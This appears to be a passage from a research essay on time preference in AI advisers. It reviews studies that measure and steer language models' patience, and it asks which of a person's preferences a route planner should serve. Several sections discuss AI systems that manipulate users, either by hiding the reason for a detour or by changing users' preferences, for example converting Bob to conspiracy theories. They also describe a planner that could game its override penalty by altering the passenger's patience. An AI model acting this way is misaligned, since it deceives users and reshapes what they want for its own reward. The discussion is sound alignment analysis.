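A lock also prevents the designer from learning. If the passenger can't enter the shop, their behaviour will never show that their tastes have changed or that the restriction has become pointless. With the planner, the passenger can override the detour to visit the friend, though the planner may misinterpret the override. If the passenger accepted the same detour on earlier evenings, no fixed pair of k and c fits both reactions. If the planner had never proposed the detour before, it might infer that c was very low and start turning off earlier. That mistake would do no harm here, because this passenger would accept the earlier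 detour too.

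## Tests of language models that advise on choices between now and later

The restaurant planner's designers set its patience by choosing a discount factor of 0.95. People also ask language models whether to take money now or wait. A language model's patience comes from its training, so researchers have to measure it from the model's answers.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the same list of eight choices. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a questionnaire designed for people, then looked for time preference inside a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) asked a larger Qwen3 model for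 advice and altered its internal activity as it answered.

| Study | Models | Choices | Human comparison | Whose choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazyaki and colleagues | 12, from six companies | 13 to 20 cents in one week, or 20 cents in four | Mentioned in the abstract, no results given | The model's own, or an assigned character's |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Four for the questionnaire, 30 for a test with deadlines | A sum today or more later; $20,000 in six months or more in ten years | Published figures for heroin patients and a control group | The model's own, or an assigned character's |
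| Mráz and Shenk | Qwen3-32B | $30 to $800 now, or up to 100 times as much after an hour to ten years | None | Advice to a user |

Only the last of the three studies has a user who describes an offer and asks what to choose. A model could choose patiently for itself and still advise people to take the money now, but none of the studies tested the same model on both its own choices and its advice.

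The user in that study also gives no information about their finances, which can matter more than patience. Suppose the offer is $100 now or $150 in a year. Someone with a debt that charges 60 per cent a year should take the $100, because putting it towards the debt means they will owe $160 less in a year. Someone with no debts and a savings account should probably wait.

### Patient by one method, impatient by another

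The questionnaire has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the answers to estimate k per day, at 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for each of Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model. The human control group had a k of 0.013. At that value, $100 in 30 days is worth $72 today, while at 0.0016 it is worth $95.

They then changed the later sum in each question, up to 20 times the immediate sum, until the model's answer flipped. By this method, Qwen3-4B had a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076, both above the human figure. At the k from the questionnaire, the model valued $100 in 30 days at $93, compared with $65 at the median k from the second method. The paper's claim that models discount several times less steeply than people is based only on the questionnaire.

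Asking for reasoning before the answer made the smaller model more erratic. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, which implies a discount rate k above 2.7, more than a thousand times its questionnaire score. The larger model, told to answer as a heroin patient, once chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately. Its stated reason was that the delay might help with impulse control.

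The written reasoning did not reliably match the answer either. Answering as a heroin patient, the smaller model chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later sum was $925. Both replies gave reasons for taking the money today. A user who got the second reply as advice would see those reasons along with a recommendation to wait.

### Whether the choices fit a discount function

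None of the three studies compared an exponential with a hyperbolic fit. In the list used by Mazyaki and colleagues, the two dates are always one week and four weeks away, so both forms fit equally well. For example, an exponential discounter with λ = 0.898 per week and a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.145 per week would both be indifferent between 14.5 cents in one week and 20 cents in four. If the dates were 52 and 55 weeks away, the exponential discounter would still accept 14.5 cents in place of the later 20, but the hyperbolic one would want about 19.

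The questionnaire uses many different delays, so it could help to separate the two forms of discounting, but its usual scoring assumes the hyperbolic form. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) explains that researchers calculate k from the answers with the hyperbolic formula. A low k therefore shows that a model often chose to wait, but not that it discounts hyperbolically. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the form of discounting in language models an open question.

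Their second method gives some evidence that Qwen3-4B's choices are neither hyperbolic nor exponential. If they were hyperbolic, every question would give the same k, but the highest value was 0.657, over 30 times the median. An exponential discounter could give different values of k at different delays, but one who discounted steeply enough to produce 0.657 within the twentyfold limit would refuse even 20 times the immediate sum at any delay over 29 days. Qwen3-4B's answer flipped within the limit on 26 of the 27 questions, many of which have delays longer than 29 days.

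Mráz and Shenk have the best data for testing the shape of the discount curve, since they estimated how large the later sum had to be at 12 delays. The required multiple of the immediate sum is 1 + kt for a hyperbolic discounter, which rises linearly with the delay t, while for an exponential discounter it grows by the same factor each day. Mráz and Shenk did not fit either curve, and their grid of multiples is coarse, with nothing between 10 and 100.

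A model's explanation of its choices is not conclusive evidence of why it made them. Mazyaki and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model why it had switched to the later payment at the seventh row of a list of choices. It cited research on hyperbolic discounting and replied that it had simulated a likely human response. When given the same list again, it switched at the fifth row. Answers like these may reflect what the model has learned about human experiments more than any stable preference for waiting.

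### Deadlines and the order of the options

Advice about the future also has to account for the user's deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this with a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. They gave each of 30 models 960 prompts. Some prompts stated when the results would be judged. When that date was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

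About half the time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose internals the researchers studied, chose the sum that would arrive too late. It mostly picked whichever option was listed first. When the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same sum in no more than 6 per cent of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the option that could meet the deadline essentially every time.

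Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' success to a crude rule of choosing the earlier payment for any deadline under ten years. The evidence does not support this for Opus 4.7, because the later payment always arrived in ten years and a model that reasoned correctly would have followed the same pattern. Moving that payment to seven years would distinguish the two explanations. The evidence for a crude rule is stronger for Sonnet 4.6, whose answers began to depend on the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years.

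With no deadline, the order of the options affected even some of the models that had done well. Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment 94 per cent of the time when it was presented second and 17 per cent when it was presented first. Averaging the two would suggest a mild preference for waiting that the model does not have. Order affected Opus 4.7 much less, with 96 and 92 per cent respectively.

The investment test also conflicts with the questionnaire. Qwen3-4B's questionnaire answers imply a discount rate, k, of 0.0025. At that rate, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 today and $100,000 in ten years about $9,900, so the model should take the earlier payment. It chose the later one 97 per cent of the time. The difference in scale could explain this, because people discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and the questionnaire offers only tens of dollars. If so, a designer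 could not use the same k for a model's advice on both small and large sums.

### Shifting the answers with a prompt

Mazyaki and colleagues tested whether instructions can make a model more patient. They told each model to be future-oriented in one condition and present-oriented in another, then compared the average discount factors implied by its choices. The averages could differ by at most 0.33 (0.95 versus 0.62). Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which generate reasoning before they answer, came close to that difference. GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented than when told to be present-oriented.

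Those two models also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in a national disaster. No model's patience changed when it was told that it was a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe. Mazyaki and colleagues suggest that this could be a failure to personalise, but a person's country is weak evidence of how patient they are, so ignoring it may be better. They didn't report human answers from the three places, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

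The instruction to be future-oriented also has an obvious right answer, to switch to the later payment as early as possible. A model that does this has shown that it can follow the instruction, but not that it would recognise an impatient user from what they say or do.

Less direct prompts can have small effects. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) told 12 models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation or earlier to act as rational investors. This instruction raised the share of rational answers to six questions about preferences by an average of 4.3 percentage points. Adding a step-by-step procedure for rational choice did not help on the three questions where they tried it.

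### Shifting the answers from inside

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Mráz and Shenk recorded these while Qwen3-32B read short-term and long-term answers to 400 questions, such as what a team could deliver in the next 30 days or where it wanted to be in ten years. They subtracted the average for short-term answers from the average for long-term answers to get a direction, then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model advised a user about money. A positive multiple should shift the advice towards waiting, and a negative one towards taking the money now.

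Each setting had 768 prompts, combining eight ratios between the sums, 12 delays and eight scales of money. At layer 40 of 64, the results were:

| Steering | Advice to wait | Later sum needed to outweigh $100 now |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly towards now | 36% | $834 |
| None | 55% | $267 |
| Strongly towards later | 80% | $112 |

The last column is a geometric average over all delays, but the effect was much larger at long delays. At ten years, the model steered towards now needed more than 56 times as much money to recommend waiting as the model steered towards later.

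Adding a random direction of the same strength gave smaller shifts with no consistent sign, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model. But long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, and Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that they may have steered this whole style of answer rather than patience alone. The effect transferred from questions about planning to questions about money, which suggests that time preference is at least part of what they steered. They did not test whether a prompt could produce the same shift, and they used only one model, with its reasoning mode off.

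Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried to find where in the model such a preference forms. They copied activations from a prompt with one deadline into a run with another and checked whether the choice changed. They also trained a simple classifier to read the preference from each layer. Most of the evidence pointed to layers 17 to 35 of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers numbered from 0. A graded representation of time, from seconds to centuries, became a binary preference for the short or long term just before the reply began.

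The classifier worked best at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, where it multiplied the odds of a long-term completion by about 3.4. Slightly stronger steering made the text worse. The same region also carried information about how reliable a chain of reasoning was, so it isn't specific to patience.

Steering gives a designer a setting similar to the planner's discount factor, but no formula relates the size of the added direction to λ or k. The same addition also has very different effects for delays of a week and ten years. The designer would therefore have to measure the advice again after each adjustment and for each kind of decision.

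### Learning a user's rate and remembering a plan

An adviser also needs to know how patient the user is. *EconEvals* (2025) includes a test whose main version derives an annual interest rate from a model's choices between money now and money later. In another version, the prompt states the interest rate the user wants the model to apply, and the model has to choose accordingly. The second version tests what an adviser does once it has the user's rate, but not whether it can work out that rate from the user's behaviour, which the restaurant planner spends its first trips doing.

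A single interest rate also can't describe a hyperbolic discounter. For someone with the human control group's k of 0.013 per day, the equivalent continuously compounded annual rate is about 400 per cent for a delay of one month, 175 per cent for one year and 39 per cent for ten years. A model that used any one of these rates would give this person advice that was wrong by their own valuation at the other delays.

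None of the three main studies tests repeated interaction with a user. The model responds to a choice and gets no feedback on whether the user took its advice. Both Mazyaki and colleagues and Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave multi-turn exchanges to future work. The three studies therefore cannot show whether an assistant would infer a user's discount rate k from rejected advice, or keep to a plan that the user later resists.

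A test of the second ability could use the choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31. The user tells the assistant they want to wait for the $110. On day 30, they write that they would rather have the $100. In half the conversations they give no reason, and in the other half they explain that an unpaid bill will cost them $20 if they leave it until tomorrow. A good assistant would mention the earlier plan in the first case and recommend the $100 in the second.

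The test would also need users whose original plan was to take the money early. A model with a k of 0.0016 would recommend the $110 on any day, so it would seem to defend the first user's plan even with no record of that plan. If another user had decided to take $100 on the thirtieth day to visit a relative and then wavered, the same model would advise them to give up the visit for an extra $10.

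### What happens after the advice

None of the three studies followed people who received the advice, so they don't show how it affects savings, health or regret. An experiment could randomly assign people to an assistant steered towards waiting or to an unsteered one, then record what they chose and how they judged the choice a year later. Counting how often each assistant recommends waiting would not be enough, because people may ignore the advice, or follow it and run short of money.

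Making the adviser more patient may not help even a person who wants to be patient. A restaurant planner that did not account for temptation would propose the direct route no matter how patient it was. To help, it would have to predict what the passenger will do at the fork, and none of these tests requires a language model to make that kind of prediction.

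## Which of a person's preferences the planner should serve

A passenger asks a self-driving car to go to a vegan restaurant but, at a fork in the road, wants doughnuts instead. Çelikok and colleagues scored trips by the long-run criterion, under which the vegan meal is worth 10 and the doughnuts 0. But at the fork, a passenger with k = 2 values the doughnuts more. Even an exact value of k doesn't determine which valuation the planner should act on. The designer has to decide, because the planner must propose some route.

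### The case for the long-run criterion

O'Donoghue and Rabin judged procrastinators by their long-run interests, treating the extra weight on the present as an error. The main argument for this is that the person would agree at almost any other time. On the way to the fork, the passenger prefers the vegan meal at every step until the last. The passenger also asked for the restaurant, and regrets the doughnuts afterwards. Dalton and Ghosal cite considerable evidence that people systematically act against their own best interest in many situations. If so, one choice at the fork is a poor guide to what is good for the passenger.

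Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, reach the same long-run criterion without having to call present bias an error. They treat a person's valuations at different moments like the interests of different people, and show that weighting each moment equally leads to that criterion. In a simple example, an evening has ten moments, and at each one the person counts that moment's reward in full and multiplies every other reward, past or future, by β = 0.5. Adding up the ten valuations gives every reward the same weight, 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, because each moment is the present once. For a hyperbolic discounter the weights are only roughly equal, because moments in the middle of the evening are close to more of the others and so get more weight.

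The argument depends on how people value the past, which their choices cannot reveal. If the person ignores rewards already received, the same sum weights the first moment's reward by 1 and the last moment's by 5.5, so a planner that used this sum would put off every pleasure to the end of the evening.

Regret is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on when the person is asked. On entering the vegan restaurant, the passenger faces −10 now and +20 one step later, which they value at −10 + 20/3 = −3.33, so they regret coming. On entering the doughnut shop, they value the visit at 10 − 10/3 = 6.67 and are glad they stopped. One step later, the passenger is enjoying the +20 if they chose the vegan restaurant and suffering the −10 if they chose the doughnut shop. Anyone who relies on regret needs a reason to count the later feeling and ignore the earlier one.

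### The case for the choice at the fork

People may choose best at a distance from temptation, or they may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and over-intellectualise it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) present both views in *Beyond Revealed Preference* and conclude that choices alone cannot settle which is right.

The planner can't settle the question by asking the passenger which should count, the request or a later change of mind. If it asks in the morning, the answer is another choice made in advance, so it can't show whether choices made in advance are the better guide. The same is true of signing up for a commitment device. If the planner asks at the fork, the answer is a choice made in the moment, so it can't show whether choices made in the moment are the better guide.

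Whitman and Rizzo similarly argue against this kind of paternalism on the grounds that an inconsistency shows that two preferences conflict, but not which one is mistaken. Sugden has proposed judging people's situations by their opportunities, without requiring their preferences to be consistent. A person who may change their mind has a reason to want their options kept open, whatever they now expect to choose. On this view, the car should set out for the restaurant and turn off for doughnuts if the passenger tells it to.

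This respects both of the passenger's instructions, but the first has little effect. A naive passenger who accepts the direct route thinks they are choosing a vegan meal but ends up eating doughnuts. Valuing opportunity is also compatible with the detour, since a passenger who knows their own weakness may want the opportunity to avoid the shop.

### Counting only what the choices agree on

Bernheim and Rangel propose using a person's choices only where they do not conflict with each other. Option x counts as a clear improvement on option y only if it is *unambiguously chosen* over y, meaning that the person never picks y when x is available.

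Bernheim and Rangel argue that a planner is left with no guidance if it tries to remove the conflict by treating "doughnuts chosen in the morning" and "doughnuts chosen at the fork" as different options. If the planner decides, the only doughnuts on offer are doughnuts chosen by the planner, and the passenger has never expressed a preference about those. The planner can learn from the passenger's choices only if it leaves the time of choosing out of the description of the options.

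For the passenger with k = 2, the three outcomes have these values:

| Outcome | Four steps before the fork | At the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Vegan meal by the direct route | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Vegan meal by the detour | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Doughnuts | 0.14 | 1.33 |

At both points, the passenger would rather reach the restaurant by the direct route than by the detour. But a naive passenger on the direct route ends up in the doughnut shop, so the planner is actually choosing between the detour and the doughnut shop. The passenger ranks those two options differently at the two points, so the criterion doesn't determine which one the planner should choose.

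It often gives no answer over long periods either. Bernheim and Rangel worked out what it requires in the present-bias model for a person who foresees their own choices. Leaving out ordinary discounting, one plan counts as better only if it still wins when its rewards are multiplied by β for every period of delay and the other plan's later rewards are multiplied by β only once. The factor compounds because each choice depends on the one the person expects to make next. With β = 0.95 and a reward due in 30 days, the person on day 29 would accept anything worth more than 95 per cent of it immediately. Foreseeing this on day 28, they would accept anything worth more than 95 per cent of that amount, and so on back to the present. O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated cinema-goer took the first film for the same reason.

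A reward in 30 days therefore has to be about 4.4 times as large as one due tomorrow before it counts as a clear improvement. For a reward in a year, the factor is about 130 million. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that when periods are short and the bias is noticeable, the criterion may help with brief procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

They also consider counting only plans chosen all at once. If the person can shift spending smoothly between dates, the best plan is then the one the person prefers at the first moment. Later preferences cannot overturn it, because nobody can observe how the person would then value past spending. This seems to favour the morning request, but the conflict in the table remains because a choice among three routes does not allow smooth trade-offs. The result also depends on when the first moment is, and it favours the doughnuts if the planner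 starts counting at the fork.

Bernheim and Rangel's more useful proposal is to disregard choices made under a mistake about the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking the wrong way, which doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. The mistakes they list include wrongly forecasting what a choice will lead to, which is why the naive passenger prefers the direct route. If the passenger knew where each route ended, they would choose the detour over the doughnuts four steps before the fork, as a sophisticated passenger does. This is a better argument for the detour than the original request, since the passenger never requested a longer route. But it gives no reason to disregard the passenger's choice at the fork, where they can see the shop and make no obvious mistake.

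### When the planner is unsure which valuation counts

Citing other work, Naik and Reck note that a rule based on agreement alone is uninformative for many policy problems. They assume that a person has true preferences and reveals them through choices in some situation, but that the planner may not know which one. The planner can then weight the valuation from each situation by the probability that it is the right one.

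Let p be the probability that the valuation four steps before the fork is right. The detour is better than the doughnuts by 0.29 under that valuation, but worse by 0.70 under the valuation at the fork. The detour therefore has the higher expected value if p is above 0.71.

However, all three outcomes have larger values at the fork because they are closer. The planner could instead convert each difference into the reward at the doughnut shop that would be worth the same. A reward there has a weight of 1/11 at the earlier point and 1/3 at the fork, so the differences become 3.1 and 2.1, and the detour is better if p is above 0.40. For p between 0.40 and 0.71, the planner's decision depends on which scale it uses. Naik and Reck compare this problem to weighing one person's welfare against another's, and do not claim to have solved it.

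If the planner cannot settle on a probability, Naik and Reck suggest choosing the option with the best worst case. When any probability is plausible, this rule favours the detour on both scales. The detour's worst-case value is 0.43 on the original scale, against 0.14 for the doughnuts, and 1.9 on the adjusted scale, against 1.5.

A planner that makes many trips can also alternate between the passenger's preferences. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, describe an AI that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. They score the bookings as if each friend at each time were a separate individual, and multiply the scores. Multiplying the number of evenings given to each of the passenger's preferences would favour an even split, since over ten evenings 5 × 5 is more than 9 × 1. A passenger who regrets every doughnut might still consider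 an even split unfair.

### Duties in place of preferences

Lawyers and doctors are *fiduciaries*, trusted agents with a legal duty of loyalty and care towards the people they act for, so they do not simply do whatever a client wants at the moment. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) applies this idea to software. The designer first settles the system's context and whom it serves, then assesses those people's best interests, and then designs the system to be loyal to those interests and careful in pursuing them.

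One legal argument for fiduciary duties is that contracts are incomplete. The passenger's request for the vegan restaurant is like an incomplete contract because it doesn't specify what the car should do at the fork. On this argument, fiduciary duties fill the gap with the standards the two sides would have agreed on if they had negotiated every detail. A passenger who understood their own habits would probably have agreed to the detour.

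Loyalty also rules out some planners. If the doughnut chain paid the manufacturer for customers, the manufacturer would have a conflict of interest, even if the passenger enjoyed every stop. Benthall and Shekman collect duties from other proposals, including making an assistant's objectives transparent, asking the user for enough input, and eliminating dark patterns, which are interface designs that push people into choices. A planner that takes the detour without explaining it would have trouble meeting the first two.

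The designer still has to decide what the passenger's best interests are. For money, trust law has the prudent investor rule, which ties a trustee's duty of care to modern portfolio theory instead of each beneficiary's personal wishes. For a diabetic passenger, medical advice might provide a similar standard. For most people's dinners there is no such standard, so the designer must still choose between the long-run criterion and the choice at the fork. Benthall and Shekman take no position on which systems the law should hold to fiduciary duties.

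*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences should not be the target, because they change and depend on context. It proposes instead that a general assistant follow the norms of a good assistant and that a specialised system follow the norms of its role. The paper also says that everyone with a relevant stake should help negotiate those norms.

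Whether the detour is acceptable then depends on the planner's job. A taxi driver who took a longer route without saying so would be at fault, even if the aim was to help the passenger's diet, but a diet coach who suggested a walk that avoided the doughnut shop would be doing what the client hired them for. A self-driving car has to act as one or the other, or ask the passenger which they want. Existing norms barely cover a driver who can predict what a passenger will want in four minutes, and the people negotiating new ones would face the same disagreement about which preference matters.

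Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a stronger objection when they argue that a reward number leaves out people's reasons. The restaurant model gives the vegan meal the same rewards whether the passenger chose it for their health, for the animals or because a friend recommended it. Someone who avoids animal products on principle may still give in at the fork, but they would be unlikely to accept that eating a doughnut made with milk and eggs was right for them at that moment. Information about the passenger's reason would give a planner better grounds for the detour than k could.

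### When the detour is manipulation

The naive passenger accepts the detour because it seems only 0.08 worse to them, which is less than the effort of overriding. They do not know that they would otherwise have stopped for doughnuts. The planner therefore benefits from having information they lack, even though it is pursuing the goal they gave it.

Keeping every option open, as Çelikok and colleagues required, protects people only if they know they have a reason to use an option and can use it without much effort. The planner that led a machine-optimistic passenger away from the restaurant indefinitely, two steps at a time, also kept every option open.

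Naik and Reck find that when it is unclear whether people's reluctance to opt out of a default is a bias or a real burden, a robust default is the option people would choose if they ignored that burden. The planner's proposal works like a default, and a naive passenger would insist on the direct route if overriding were no burden. This is another reason the detour needs more justification than the passenger's failure to override it.

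Disclosure could provide one. Suppose the car says that it is taking a slightly longer route because the passenger usually stops for doughnuts on the other one. A passenger who doesn't believe this reacts to the detour as before, but a passenger who believes it compares the detour with the doughnuts they would otherwise have, and gains 0.29. They would therefore accept the detour even if overriding took no effort. Disclosure might help the steep discounters with a low c, whom the planner in the simulations could not help.

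A warning would work only if people believed it. Fedyk's subjects expected present bias in others but not in themselves, so a record of the passenger's own last ten trips may be more convincing than a general prediction. Mentioning doughnuts might also make some people want them. Still, disclosure distinguishes the two planners well. The detour to the restaurant would still work if the car explained it honestly, but a passenger who learned that the car would keep turning away from the restaurant would take the wheel.

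Whether prior consent justifies a planner's action depends on what the person agreed to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to forget this and help her order fast food. Alice has authorised a refusal that would override her later choice. The passenger only has to agree to a longer route, and can still turn off it. Because a detour requires less of the person, general permission given in advance is better grounds for it than for locking the doughnut shop.

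The permission has to be specific enough to understand. Benthall and Shekman note that most people do not read the contracts they accept online, and that a system trained to maximise a measure such as advertising clicks can learn to use an interface that gets people's consent without informing them. A passenger who read "personalised routing" in the terms of service would not know that it had anything to do with doughnuts.

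### Planners that change what people want

So far the planner has changed only the route, but changing the passenger's tastes might be easier for a more capable one. In another version of Alice's story, the assistant learned during training that soothing her health concerns leads to more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly content, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

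Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the person's reward function change, partly in response to what the AI does. They compare eight objectives that an AI could maximise:

| Objective | What counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Everything, by the person's last preferences | Ignores every earlier objection |
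| Initial reward | Everything, by the person's first preferences | Can lock people into them or leave them unhappy |
| Natural shifts | Each moment, by the preferences the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve those preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, with no influence on preferences allowed | May leave the AI able to do very little |
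| Myopic reward | Only the next step | Still allows influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Everything, by one set of preferences that the designer picks | The designer has to justify the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Only policies that no possible set of preferences rates below inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Bob's case shows the problem with real-time reward. He does not want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. But seeing it makes him want them, so each later one scores +100. Over three or more steps, the AI scores highest by converting him. Serving a person's initial preferences can also go wrong, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then dislikes and keeps him there.

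The restaurant planner would have a similar incentive if it could influence the passenger's k. Its designer penalises it for overrides, and only passengers with k in a middle range override the direct route. The planner could avoid the penalty by making the passenger more patient, or by making them so impatient that taking the wheel no longer seemed worth the effort. Making them less patient would also make them worse at keeping plans in the rest of their life.

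Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count. Their formal definition of influence only compares what happens with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, so it does not distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. They show that the same mathematical model can describe harmful or welcome influence, depending on the situation it is taken to represent.

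### Reversal, change of mind or noise

The planner should not treat every change of mind as a temptation. A discounting reversal comes from the passage of time alone, while the outcomes and information stay the same. Kanwal and Tran distinguish such reversals from changes that come with age, circumstances or a person's own actions.

In the restaurant model, the distinction is between the rewards and the weights on them. The passenger who gives in at the fork would still get +20 from the vegan meal, and only its weight relative to the doughnuts has changed. If each reward counts as the passenger experiences it, the meal is still worth 10 in total, so real-time reward agrees with the long-run criterion. But if the passenger has gone off vegan food and the +20 has fallen to +8, the meal is worth −2 in total, and they prefer doughnuts at any distance. A planner that still proposed the detour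 would be acting on a preference they no longer have.

An override at the fork looks the same in both cases. The planner has to compare it with what the passenger wants at other times:

| Cause of the override | Next morning's request | At the fork on later trips |
|---|---|---|
| Steep discounting | Vegan restaurant | Doughnuts again |
| A change of taste | Doughnuts | Doughnuts |
| A friend in the shop that evening | Vegan restaurant | Usually vegan |
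| A careless choice | Vegan restaurant | Usually vegan |

Once the detour works, the passenger no longer reaches the fork, so the morning request is the most useful sign that their tastes have changed. The planner should therefore ask for a destination on each trip instead of assuming the old one. This sign is imperfect because some people will keep asking for the healthy option because it sounds better.

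Carelessness is common enough to matter. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons, both within sessions and across sessions, over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to consider fewer factors as time went on, while others varied more randomly. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow a person's considered changes of view and ignore those caused by tiredness or inattention, but that choices alone do not distinguish the two. Choosing a kidney recipient differs from choosing dinner, and none of these changes involved temptation. But if people answer the same serious question differently within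 two weeks, one override on the way to a restaurant is weak evidence of what a person prefers.

The planner's detours can also change the preferences it is trying to measure. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. After fifty detours, a passenger may ask for the vegan restaurant because they have grown to like it. Kanwal and Tran want people to endorse such changes on reflection, but the contented Alice would endorse hers too. The passenger's agreement is more convincing if the planner explains the detour before the first trip, before any detours could have changed their tastes.
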